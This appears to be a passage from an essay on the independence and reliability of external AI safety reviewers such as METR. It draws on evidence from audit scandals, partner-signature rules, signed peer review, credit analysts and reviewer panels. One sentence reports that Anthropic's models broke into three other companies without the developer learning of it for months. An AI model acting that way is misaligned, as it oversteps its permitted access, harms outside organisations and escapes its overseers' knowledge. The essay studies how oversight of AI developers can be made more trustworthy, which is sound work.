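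Investors reacted much less than clients did. Skinner and Srinivasan found only a very small fall in the clients' share prices on the days of bad news. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found a significant fall, and a smaller one among the clients of rival auditors. A shared reputation may therefore belong partly to the whole profession, and a scandal at one AI evaluator could hurt the others.

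In Japan, partners sign audit reports in their own names alongside the firm's, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether departing clients kept their old auditors. The companies that moved to an unconnected firm in 2006 left over audit quality, and none of them kept a signing partner from the year before. When the rest of the firm closed in 2007, more than a quarter of the clients that moved to each of the other firms kept a signing partner. Andersen's clients had often left the firm but kept their auditors, so there is no general rule about which reputation survives a scandal.

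PwC's reaction is the best evidence that people who share a name will police one another. PwC sent senior auditors from the United States and Britain to correct the problems and pressed for reforms that ChuoAoyama's leaders thought unnecessary. Then it set up a smaller, stricter firm called Aarata, which took clients such as Sony and Toyota, and renamed what was left of ChuoAoyama as Misuzu. When accounting irregularities were found at another client, Nikko Cordial, PwC announced that Misuzu would close, giving up a large part of its Japanese business to protect its name elsewhere.

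PwC was slow to act, however. The firm's auditors had played a part in three earlier accounting scandals. Those scandals came from Chuo, which had 310 partners when it merged in 2000 with Aoyama, which had 37. Aoyama's partners then shared the blame for Chuo's conduct, much as newcomers do in Tirole's model. The new name let many of them escape that blame. Former Aoyama staff made up most of Aarata, and 14 of Aoyama's 23 remaining clients followed them, compared with 11 of Chuo's 307.

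ChuoAoyama's clients left because they wanted investors to believe their accounts. An AI developer would have the same reason to leave a disgraced evaluator only if it needed somebody to believe its safety claims. A developer that just wanted a review on record might prefer to keep an evaluator known for being easy to please.

### Two very small practices

Bernard Madoff's auditor, David Friehling, worked at a small New York practice, Friehling & Horowitz, and had almost no colleagues to share the blame. He signed off the accounts of Madoff, who ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2009), alleged that Friehling and his firm had only pretended to audit the accounts from 1991 to 2008. Supporters of named reviewers might take the earlier cases as proof that partners use their firms to avoid personal blame, but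 that would not easily explain this one.

The Financial Times (2009) reported that Friehling earned $186,000 a year from Madoff's business and that prosecutors did not charge him with knowing about the Ponzi scheme. With the 10% chance of discovery from the invented example, honesty would have been more profitable for him only if his reputation was worth more than $1.86 million. He also had his own money invested with Madoff, and the SEC accused him of trying to hide this by putting the account in his wife's name. The encyclopedia entry *David G. Friehling* reports that he pleaded guilty in November 2009 and agreed to forfeit $3.18 million.

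The American Institute of CPAs runs a programme in which accountants review one another's audit work, which might have caught Friehling. But the blog post *Selling Your Soul for $186,000 a year* (2009) reports that his firm escaped review by writing to the institute every year for 15 years to say that it did no audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Madoff Auditor Charged with Securities Fraud* (2009) reports that the institute expelled him only on the day he was charged. Friehling's name was on the firm and his signature was on the work. But signing gives an auditor a strong incentive to do honest work only if he has a reputation worth keeping, and hardly anyone outside Madoff's circle had reason to know who Friehling was.

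DeAngelo's theory explains Friehling fairly well, since he relied heavily on one client. It explains BF Borgers, an American firm with hundreds of clients, less well. King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) notes that the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, was its only audit partner. He had a large deposit to lose and no partners to share the loss, so *m* in the formula was one. Both DeAngelo and the supporters of named reviewers would have expected him to be careful.

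The SEC (2024) accused Borgers and his firm of failing to follow auditing standards in work included in more than 1,500 filings, and of fabricating documents to make the work look proper. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a combined $14 million, and accepted permanent suspensions.

One explanation is that the temptation to skimp grew along with the deposit, because a firm saves money on every audit it skimps on. The clients may also have cared little about quality, so the threat of losing them for bad work may have been weaker than it looked. Two and a half years of bad audits had evidently not stopped the firm from winning work. Donald Trump's media company had hired it only 37 days before the charges, according to ABC News' *The SEC charges Trump Media's newly hired auditing firm with 'massive fraud'*, though the charges had nothing to do with that company's audit.

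### Choosing cases by their failures

All five auditors are in this comparison because something went wrong. Nobody wrote about successes such as a partner reporting a client's fraud because colleagues were watching, or a sole practitioner turning down a dishonest client to protect a good name. Cases of failure can refute the claim that one kind of reputation always works, but they can't show which kind fails more often.

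Lists of scandals are especially misleading for comparing large firms with small ones. Suppose that large firms fail in 10 of 100,000 audits and small practices in 2 of 1,000 (these figures are also invented). Newspapers would report five scandals at large firms for every one at a small practice, even though small practices failed twenty times as often. Large firms also audit the companies whose collapse makes headlines, and some failures never come to light.

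The studies of Andersen, KPMG and ChuoAoyama are also limited because they measure what clients and investors did after a failure. For reputation to keep auditors honest, auditors must expect such a reaction and change their behaviour beforehand, which none of these studies observed. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) note that earlier research on auditors' reputations relied on rare events: a famous audit failure, a regulator's finding of poor work, or the collapse of a firm. They instead studied what happens to an audit office when it wins or loses a major client in the ordinary course of business. These events are closer to most auditors' experience, but there is far too little AI auditing yet to repeat the study.

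## Whether signing a name changes the work

Several countries have made audit partners sign or disclose their names without changing which firms do the audits, so researchers can compare the same firms' work before and after. This tests the effect of personal reputation more directly than looking at what happened to auditors whose failures became famous.

A partner whose name is on an audit report may feel more responsible for it, and investors can look up what else that partner has approved. The large audit firms have long replied that naming partners would make little difference, because inspectors, colleagues and lawsuits already give them reason to be careful.

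### Britain and the Netherlands

In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge of an audit has had to sign it personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under this rule with the year before. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs of it in the clients' accounts. One sign was abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from bookkeeping estimates and isn't explained by the company's circumstances. Managers who want to flatter their accounts often do it through these estimates, and a strict auditor should stop them.

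Abnormal accruals fell after the signature rule took effect. Companies became less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors more often attached reservations to their reports. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe produced broadly similar results. One comparison, with 2,104 observations, found a surprisingly large fall in abnormal accruals of 0.041, or roughly 4% of a company's assets.

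Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts' forecasts for British companies also improved relative to forecasts for companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Liu attributes part of the improvement to better audits.

The timing makes both results hard to interpret. The first signed audits covered the worst of the financial crisis, when auditors had many other reasons to be cautious. Comparing Britain with other countries removes this problem only if the crisis affected auditors everywhere in the same way. The Companies Act that introduced the signature also made it a crime for auditors to knowingly or recklessly approve a misleading report. Both changes arrived at about the same time, so a British partner in 2009 may have been more worried about prosecution than about signing their name.

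The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures either, and introduced them to comply with a European Union rule. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits after the change with earlier ones and with audits in Britain, which did not adopt signatures at the same time. They found no substantial change on any of several measures. They note that this can't prove signatures had no effect, but their calculations suggest they would have detected an economically important one.

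*Frontier AI Auditing* cites only Carcello and Li to support its claim that signatures improve audits. The claim is too confident, because the Dutch study had been in print for more than a decade when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues also favor signatures because of the risk of front men, and that reason doesn't depend on whether signing makes anyone more careful.

### Naming partners in the United States

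The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, suggested in 2009 that audit partners personally sign their reports, then gradually backed away from the idea over the next six years. Audit firms warned that partners named in the report itself would face more lawsuits and might respond with unnecessary checks. They also thought a signature would make readers believe one person had done the whole team's work. Under the final rule, the report carries only the firm's name, and the firm files the partner's name on a separate form, which the PCAOB posts on its website. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, voted for this compromise but had wanted partners to sign, rather than "simply being identified in a newly developed form".

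The rule took effect on 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audits were better, quicker and more expensive in the rule's first year. But Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification*, showed why a simple comparison with the previous year is misleading. They first made that comparison and found that two measures of quality improved, a third got worse and fees rose. They then checked whether the same changes had happened at companies the rule didn't affect.

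The researchers compared audits by newly named partners with audits at two other groups of US companies. The first group consisted of large companies that already named their audit partner at the annual meeting and posted a recording or transcript online, so the public learned nothing new about their partners from the rule. The second had received their audit reports in the months just before the rule began. If naming partners improved audits, audits by newly named partners should have improved more than those in either group. On eight of nine measures they did not, but companies with newly named partners did become quicker to include bad news in their earnings. Their audit fees rose about 4% more than those in the first group, but no more than those in the second.

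The sample covered between 2,203 and 3,226 newly affected companies, depending on the measure, so the lack of statistical significance is probably not just due to a small sample. In the comparison with companies that already named their partners, the plausible range for the effect on abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the most favourable figure, the fall of 0.019, is less than half the British estimate.

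Cunningham and colleagues did find some evidence of lower abnormal accruals at clients with weak financial controls or a high risk of being sued. These are the clients that could most embarrass a named partner, so the effect may be real. But the researchers tested eleven characteristics of clients and auditors on several measures each, so a few positive results would probably turn up by chance.

We can't tell from the American studies whether a signature would have done more than an entry on a form. Someone who signs a report has to decide, at that moment, whether they are willing to vouch for it, while a partner whose firm files a form up to 35 days later may hardly notice the filing. But the Dutch partners did sign, and their audits did not measurably improve.

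Investors also seem to have made little use of the names. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early research found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB released the forms. But Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if they learned that its audit partner had another client that had to correct its accounts. People apparently care about a partner's record when they are shown it, but may not look for it themselves. A name on an AI safety verdict would probably be more useful next to a list of that person's earlier verdicts and how they turned out.

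Naming people can also change which assignments they get. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye model a firm that worries about losing its best partners once outsiders can see who they are. The firm may assign partners to the wrong clients to make them less visible, even though this makes the audits worse. An AI evaluator might have the same incentive if its best staff could easily find work at the companies they assess.

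### Signed peer review

Scientific journals offer cleaner evidence, because an editor can randomly choose which reviewers must reveal their names. Reviewers traditionally know who wrote a paper but stay anonymous themselves. From the late 1990s the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran a series of trials of what happens when reviewers lose that anonymity.

In the *BMJ* trial reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999), each paper had two reviewers, one of whom would be identified to the authors. Walsh, Rooney and colleagues ran a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2000. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) describes the next *BMJ* trial. By then the journal's reviewers were already signing their reports to authors, and the trial tested whether they would work differently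 if the public might read the reports too.

| Trial | Reviews analysed | Who would newly learn the reviewer's name | Quality of review | Recommendation | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BMJ*, 1999 | 226 | The authors | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | 354 | The authors | About 5% higher when signed | More favourable when signed | Longer when signed |
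| *BMJ*, 2010 | 471 | Readers of the journal's website, if it published the paper | No significant difference | No significant difference | 25 minutes longer |

Walsh and colleagues also found that signed reviews were more courteous. The reviewers may have been trying harder to be useful, or may just have been thinking about meeting the authors later.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials of this kind, leaving out the 2010 trial because everyone in it signed. Reviewers who knew that authors or fellow reviewers would see their names wrote slightly better reviews, by 0.14 standard deviations. That is about a tenth of a point on the *BMJ*'s five-point scale, and the journal's editors considered anything below 0.4 points too small to matter.

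The effect on recommendations was larger. The odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection fell by 44%. If half of anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting a paper, about 36% of named reviewers would do so. The size of this effect varied considerably between trials, and the plausible range is between a fall to 25% and almost no change.

This looks like leniency, but it could also be fairness. Anonymous reviewers can be harsh to rivals without facing consequences, and Bruce and colleagues found no trial that checked whether the rejected papers deserved rejection. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) came closer to testing accuracy in an older *BMJ* experiment. They put eight deliberate weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers, asking some to sign. On average the reviewers spotted two of the eight, and those asked to sign did no better than the rest. Readers mainly need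 a reviewer of a safety claim to spot flaws, so this result is strong evidence against expecting much from signatures.

More recent research has reached broadly similar conclusions. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 literature review, concludes that naming reviewers generally has a neutral to positive effect on quality. It cites an analysis of journals from the publisher MDPI, where signing is optional, in which signed reviews were on average 15% longer. But reviewers who write longer reviews may be more likely to sign them. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reviews scored about 5% higher at a journal with named reviewers than at one with anonymous reviewers. The two journals covered different fields, so the difference may not be due to naming.

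In the 2010 trial, authors also rated the reviews of their papers before they knew the journal's decision. When the reviewer had recommended rejection, authors scored the review 0.6 points lower than the editors did, even though nobody had told the authors the recommendation. AI companies are likely to rate their critics similarly, so a company's satisfaction with its reviewer is weak evidence of the review's quality.

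### Who refuses to sign

These trials cover only reviewers who agreed to take part. Walsh and colleagues asked 322 reviewers to sign and 245 agreed, so the comparison left out about a quarter of them. In the 1999 *BMJ* trial, 35% of reviewers declined if the authors would learn their names, compared with 23% if they could stay anonymous.

The 2010 trial had a higher refusal rate, 55%, which van Rooyen and colleagues treat as a disadvantage of posting reviews online. The rate is limited evidence that posting deters reviewers, because most of those who declined said they were too busy or never replied, and the *BMJ* had no figure for how many would have declined anyway. When they declined, reviewers knew about the study but not which group they would be in. Nobody who had agreed to review withdrew on learning that the review might appear online.

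Reviewers seem to mind publication much less than being named. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied five journals that began publishing their reviews, using data on 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. Publication did not noticeably reduce people's willingness to review or change their recommendations. But only 8.1% of reviewers chose to reveal their names.

Few people can judge AI companies' safety claims, so losing even one reviewer in eight would do more harm there than at a medical journal, which can usually find a replacement. The harm would be greater if the most critical reviewers were the ones who refused, but none of these trials could test whether they were.

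### Figure skating after 2002

Figure skating has tried the opposite reform. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russian pair, apparently in exchange for Russian support for French ice dancers. She later withdrew this, but officials awarded a second set of gold medals to the Canadian runners-up and changed the rules so that the public could still see who was on a panel and what marks it gave, but not which judge had given which mark. The idea was that nobody would pay for a vote they couldn't check.

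But anonymity also stopped journalists and fans from checking skating judges for bias. The economist Eric Zitzewitz, in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), got round this by measuring how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country was on the panel. This advantage, which reflects both the judge's own patriotism and any favours arranged with other judges, grew slightly after judging became anonymous. Skating introduced other changes at the same time, including a new scoring system, so anonymity may not have caused the increase. But it evidently did not eliminate the bias, and the sport went back to naming judges in 2016.

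The Future of Life Institute's panel keeps individual grades confidential, much as figure skating did when judges' scores were anonymous. This secrecy hides biased reviewers, but it also makes it harder for a company to punish a reviewer for grading strictly.

Zitzewitz had earlier compared skating with ski jumping, where judges also favoured their compatriots and the public could see each judge's marks. Biased ski jumping judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics, while biased skating judges were more likely to be. He connected this difference to who chose the judges. The international federation chose them in ski jumping, and national federations chose them in skating. A national federation could use a judge's public record to find someone loyal. If AI companies choose their own reviewers, signed verdicts would help them find loyal reviewers in the same way.

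### When honest advisers hide what they think

Concern for reputation can distort advice even when nobody is corrupt. The economist Stephen Morris showed how in *Political Correctness* (2001). His example is a social scientist who opposes racism but concludes from the evidence that affirmative action is a bad way to fight it. A policymaker who hears this may suspect her of racism and ignore her advice in future. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, even though she and the policymaker want the same thing.

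The same reasoning applies to a safety reviewer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all systems are safe and that readers think there is a 30% chance that the reviewer is controlled by the company and would call any system safe. Otherwise, the reviewer honestly reports what the evidence suggests, which is right 80% of the time.

If the reviewer calls a system safe, readers should raise their estimate of the chance that the reviewer is captured from 30% to 46%, because a captured reviewer always says this and an honest one says it only half the time. If the system later turns out to be safe, the estimate falls only to 35%, which is still higher than before the review. A warning clears the reviewer completely, even if it later proves wrong, because a captured reviewer would never give one.

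An honest reviewer who wants to be believed next time has a reason to warn about a system even when it looks safe. Readers who understand this will take the warnings less seriously. In Morris's model, an adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information.

Concern for reputation can also push a reviewer toward approval. People inside an AI company may suspect that a reviewer is an alarmist who would object to anything. A reviewer who wants to keep their respect then loses standing by giving a warning and gains it by approving. Most reviewers have both audiences, and the two pressures would cancel out only by luck. An institute that worries about its reputation has the same problem, but a named individual bears the suspicion alone.

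### Who learns the name

When a journal reviewer signs a review, the authors learn who wrote it. An AI company usually knows who its reviewers are already, because it has given them access and answered their questions for weeks. Any leniency that comes from being known to the company is therefore probably present whether or not the published report names the reviewers.

The 2010 *BMJ* trial is the closest parallel to naming METR's staff on its reports, because authors knew the reviewers' names in both groups and the groups differed only in whether the public knew them too. The trial suggests that reviewers would spend a little more time if their names were public, but that their verdicts would change little. The parallel isn't exact, since a medical author can seldom offer the reviewer a job or end access that the reviewer's next project needs. A reviewer who wants the job or the access,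 or who has friends on the company's safety team, has more reason to be gentle than anyone in the journal trials. A public signature would offset this only if readers who care about accuracy could tell good verdicts from bad ones and had some influence over who gets the next assignment.

Hiding from the company who reached the verdict might do more. An institute could have one group deal with the company and another, whose names the company never learns, write the conclusion from the evidence collected. This would suit document review better than embedded work, and in such a small field the company might guess the names anyway. Somebody would also have to judge the hidden reviewers' work, as the *BMJ*'s editors did when they scored each review without knowing which group it came from. An overseer like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could do this and keep a record for each reviewer,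 so that careless reviewers would still face consequences.

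## How far the verdict depends on the person

A record of each reviewer's past verdicts is worth keeping only if reviewers differ in lasting ways. If any two researchers at METR would reach the same verdict on the same evidence, readers mostly need to know only that METR did the review. If the two would often disagree, readers also need to know who did it, or METR needs to assign several people to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI evaluators differ in this way, but researchers have tested credit analysts, auditors and scientific reviewers.

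### Generous analysts and generous agencies

A credit analyst who gives high ratings may be generous or may cover strong companies. To tell the difference, researchers compare the analyst only with others who rated the same companies at the same time. Suppose an analyst at Moody's rates ten companies, on average, one step higher than S&P and Fitch do. Moody's as a whole might be generous, but if its other analysts rate their companies about the same as S&P and Fitch do, the higher ratings come from this analyst.

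Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, compared the influence of individual analysts and their agencies on the credit ratings of 1,721 companies from 2000 to 2011. Lasting differences between analysts explained 27% to 30% of the variation in ratings of the same company in the same quarter. Differences between the three agencies explained less than 4%.

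To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the analysts' names among the ratings 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In the main version, the real names explained more than any of the shuffled ones. In the two strictest versions, which allowed each agency to treat particular industries or companies differently, about 6% of the shuffles explained more than the real names, so the result is less secure than the main version suggests.

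The differences between analysts were also modest, and ratings depended far more on the company than on the analyst. One standard deviation in the analysts' effect was 0.46 of a step on a 21-step scale, while the standard deviation of all ratings was about 3.5 steps.

Even so, the differences between analysts persisted despite a procedure that should have reduced them, in which analysts propose a rating and a committee votes on it. The committee may rely heavily on the analysts' account of the company because the analysts met its managers. Analysts with more years at the agency were more accurate, but analysts also became more generous and less accurate the longer they covered a company. This effect is a drawback of assigning an AI auditor to one developer for several years.

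### Auditors who fail more than once

Audits are harder to study this way because a company normally has one auditor at a time. Researchers have to compare an auditor's work across companies and years, and adjust for other differences. They also need to know who did each audit. Much of the evidence comes from China, where two auditors usually sign each report, a senior one who makes the important decisions and a junior one who does most of the fieldwork.

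Gul, Wu and Yang (2013), in *Do individual auditors affect audit quality?*, found large differences between individual Chinese auditors, at both big and small firms. According to Huang's *The Effect of Individual Auditors on Audit Quality*, the three studied 878 auditors and 14,802 company-years from 1998 to 2009. Taking account of who signed the audit improved their ability to explain audit quality by 7% to 34%, depending on the measure. The gap between a cautious auditor and an aggressive one could be as large as 2.6% in the client's return on assets (profit relative to total assets). Huang adds that audit firms standardise their procedures and centralise some decisions, but still leave auditors room for judgement.

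Bad audits also cluster by person. *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors* (2017) reports that Chinese auditors who had failed on one audit did worse work for their other clients, in the same year and in other years. There was little sign that their colleagues in the same office did worse. *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits* (Francis and Michas, 2013) found that an office with one bad audit tends to do poorer work for its other clients. The Chinese result suggests that one or two people may be responsible for much of the pattern within offices.

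Investors seem to agree that the person matters. According to *Stock Price Contagion Effects of Low-Quality Audits* (2019), share prices fell at honest Chinese companies whose audit partner had also audited a fraudulent one. Prices fell further when the partner belonged to one of the ten largest audit firms, so investors evidently took no reassurance from a big firm's name.

The people who sign do not account for all of this. *The effect of individual auditor quality on audit outcomes* finds that the quality of the whole audit team matters much more than that of any single type of employee. The Chinese data identify only the signers, so some of their apparent skill or carelessness may belong to people who worked under them. A reader of a METR report would probably learn more from a list of everyone who worked on it than from one signature.

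### Two committees for one paper

These studies detect only lasting tendencies, such as a habit of rating everything high. They miss most cases in which two equally strict people disagree about a particular company. Measuring all the disagreement requires different people to judge the same thing separately.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

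| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 is how often two committees would disagree if each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, which is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the time. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but they were closer to a lottery than to perfect agreement. Although they all used the same forms, and each had several reviewers who could discuss the paper and read the authors' replies, acceptance still depended a good deal on which committee received the paper.

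Many of these papers were borderline, which makes the disagreement less alarming. If near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16%. When the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the members said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

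Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and their disagreement over these flags is more worrying for anyone who wants to use reviewers to find safety problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict. Still, the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a paper had no ethical problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what deserved a flag, and there is at least as much uncertainty about what should count as a warning sign in a frontier model.

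### When the applications are all good

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers judge 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement about their quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* adds that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. That is a reason to read a reviewer's list of problems before the grade.

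However, all 25 applications were of high quality, and when applications hardly differ, small disagreements are enough to change their order. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee studied 72 applications to a biomedical programme in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications and not between reviewers, was 0.37 or 0.43 for the full set, depending on the statistical method. It was low and sometimes zero when they kept only the best applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones.

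Reviewers of AI companies will therefore probably agree when a safety framework is terrible but disagree about which leading developer is safest. If every reviewer calls the risk from every current model "low", they agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show whether they could recognise a dangerous model.

### What a record can correct

Cortes and Lawrence divide each NeurIPS score into three parts:

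score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General leniency accounted for only about 16% of the disagreement over a given paper (0.24 out of 1.51). Most of the rest came from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular paper, and readers can't correct for that by looking up the reviewer's average score.

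Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found that leniency mattered even less in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Adjusting every score for how strict the reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than the average, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ. So putting the best experts on a safety review may improve the verdict without making it more predictable.

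A person's record seems more useful for credit ratings than for peer review, but even among rating analysts it would explain well under half of the disagreement. Readers need more than one opinion to deal with the rest.

### The arithmetic of panels

Suppose each reviewer's verdict differs from the truth by an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*. Adding up *n* verdicts gives a total error with variance *nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average:

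*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The table shows this as a percentage of one reviewer's variance.

| Reviewers | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| 7 | 14% | 31% | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 53% | 81% |

The AI Safety Index has a panel of seven reviewers. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average score from a panel that size has 14% of the error variance of a single reviewer's score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it has 57%. On a 100-point scale where one reviewer is typically wrong by 10 points, the panel's average is typically wrong by 3.8 points in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

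A panel's variance can't fall below *ρσ*², however large the panel is. Two reviewers with independent errors are therefore as good as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. It can even be worth adding a weaker reviewer who thinks differently. If the second reviewer has 50% more error variance than the first, but independent errors, the variance of their average is 62.5% of the first reviewer's. It is 90% if the second reviewer is as good as the first but their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

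Averaging is also the wrong way to treat a serious flaw that only one person finds. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw. In the old *BMJ* experiment, reviewers spotted on average two of eight deliberate weaknesses. If each reviewer had a 25% chance of spotting each weakness, independently of the others, seven reviewers would together find about seven of the eight. But if half the reviewers spotted each of four weaknesses and nobody could spot the other four, the average would still be two, and seven reviewers would never find more than four.

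### The same documents and the same friends

Nobody has measured *ρ* for reviewers of AI safety claims, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But it is probably high, because reviewers of a risk report read the same document and so all miss whatever the company left out or didn't know. For example, Anthropic found out only months later that its models had broken into three other companies. Having more people read its documents in the meantime would not have revealed the break-ins.

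The reviewers also tend to have read the same research and to know one another, so they may share assumptions about which dangers deserve attention. If most of them worry about models that deceive their developers, a panel might examine that risk repeatedly and give much less thought to the risk of a careless contractor.

Agreement between reviewers can't show whether they are right, because they would also agree if they all made the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence describe two committees that select papers by counting each paper's references. The committees would be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. The low agreement at NeurIPS is in one way good news, because it means much of each reviewer's error was personal and could be removed by averaging across reviewers.

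A panel of AI reviewers could reduce the correlation by working from different evidence. One member might interview staff while another tests the model and a third searches the company's logs. Members from computer security or aviation might miss technical points but ask questions that AI researchers wouldn't. All members should write down their verdicts before discussing them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion brought the members of a mock grant panel closer together while different panels moved further apart, so a reader who saw only one panel could mistake its agreement for accuracy.

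### Second reviewers and house methods

An institute could get some of the benefits of a panel by having a second person check each verdict. A checker who reads only a colleague's draft can catch bad reasoning, but will probably be misled by any errors in the evidence the colleague chose to include. A junior checker may also hesitate to contradict the head of the team. The check is more useful if the second reviewer starts from the original evidence without knowing the first verdict, but it then takes nearly as much work as a second review.

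House methods, such as a fixed list of tests or rules for what counts as strong evidence, can make each reviewer more accurate while making reviewers' errors more alike. Suppose a method halves each reviewer's error variance but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6. The error variance of a seven-person panel's average then rises slightly, from 31% to 33% of a single reviewer's original variance. House methods are therefore most useful when one person or small team writes the verdict. They are less useful to an institute that can get several independent opinions, and if every institute adopts the same method, readers gain little from comparing their verdicts.

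Better procedures may also reduce disagreement only slightly. In the Norwegian data, reviewers responsible for examining an application in depth disagreed only about 6% less than the average. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured forms are more promising than trying to correct individual reviewers, but expect only small gains even from these.

METR could measure how much its verdicts depend on who writes them by copying the NeurIPS experiment. It could give two teams the same confidential evidence, keep them apart until both had written a conclusion, and publish how far the conclusions differed. The developer would not have to give a second institute access. Duplicating the November assessment of Anthropic would have roughly doubled the work. The second team could have reduced the extra work by reusing the first team's measurements and repeating only the analysis,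 but that would have hidden any disagreement about what to measure.

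## Careers, friendships and pressure from inside

Two separate teams at METR would reach more independent conclusions, but people on both might have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there one day. This pressure doesn't depend on who pays the institution. An institution can protect its staff from it, for example by taking people off a client's case when they start looking for a job with that client. But managers may have similar friendships and career hopes, and they can pass the pressure on to their staff.

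The record of older professions is not encouraging.

### Rating analysts who changed sides

Since 2010, American law has required credit rating agencies to tell the SEC when a former analyst joins a company that the analyst helped to rate. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used these notices to identify such analysts. They compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company. A gap that opened shortly before the analyst left would suggest that the analyst had favoured the future employer.

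The departing analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to the other agency's and became less informative about those companies' credit quality. The analysts did not become more lenient with other companies, so their past ratings would have given readers little warning.

The committees that vote on ratings evidently did not stop the favours. The 2010 law is meant to catch them afterwards. If an analyst joins a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the agency has to check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct it if necessary.

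Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. She followed the careers of Moody's analysts who rated structured products in the 2000s. She measured their accuracy by how much their ratings later had to change, compared with those of other analysts who rated similar securities. The more accurate analysts were more likely to be hired by the investment banks that put such securities together, so the hope of a banking job can motivate analysts to do good work. But the analysts who left for banks were not more accurate when they rated securities from their future employer.

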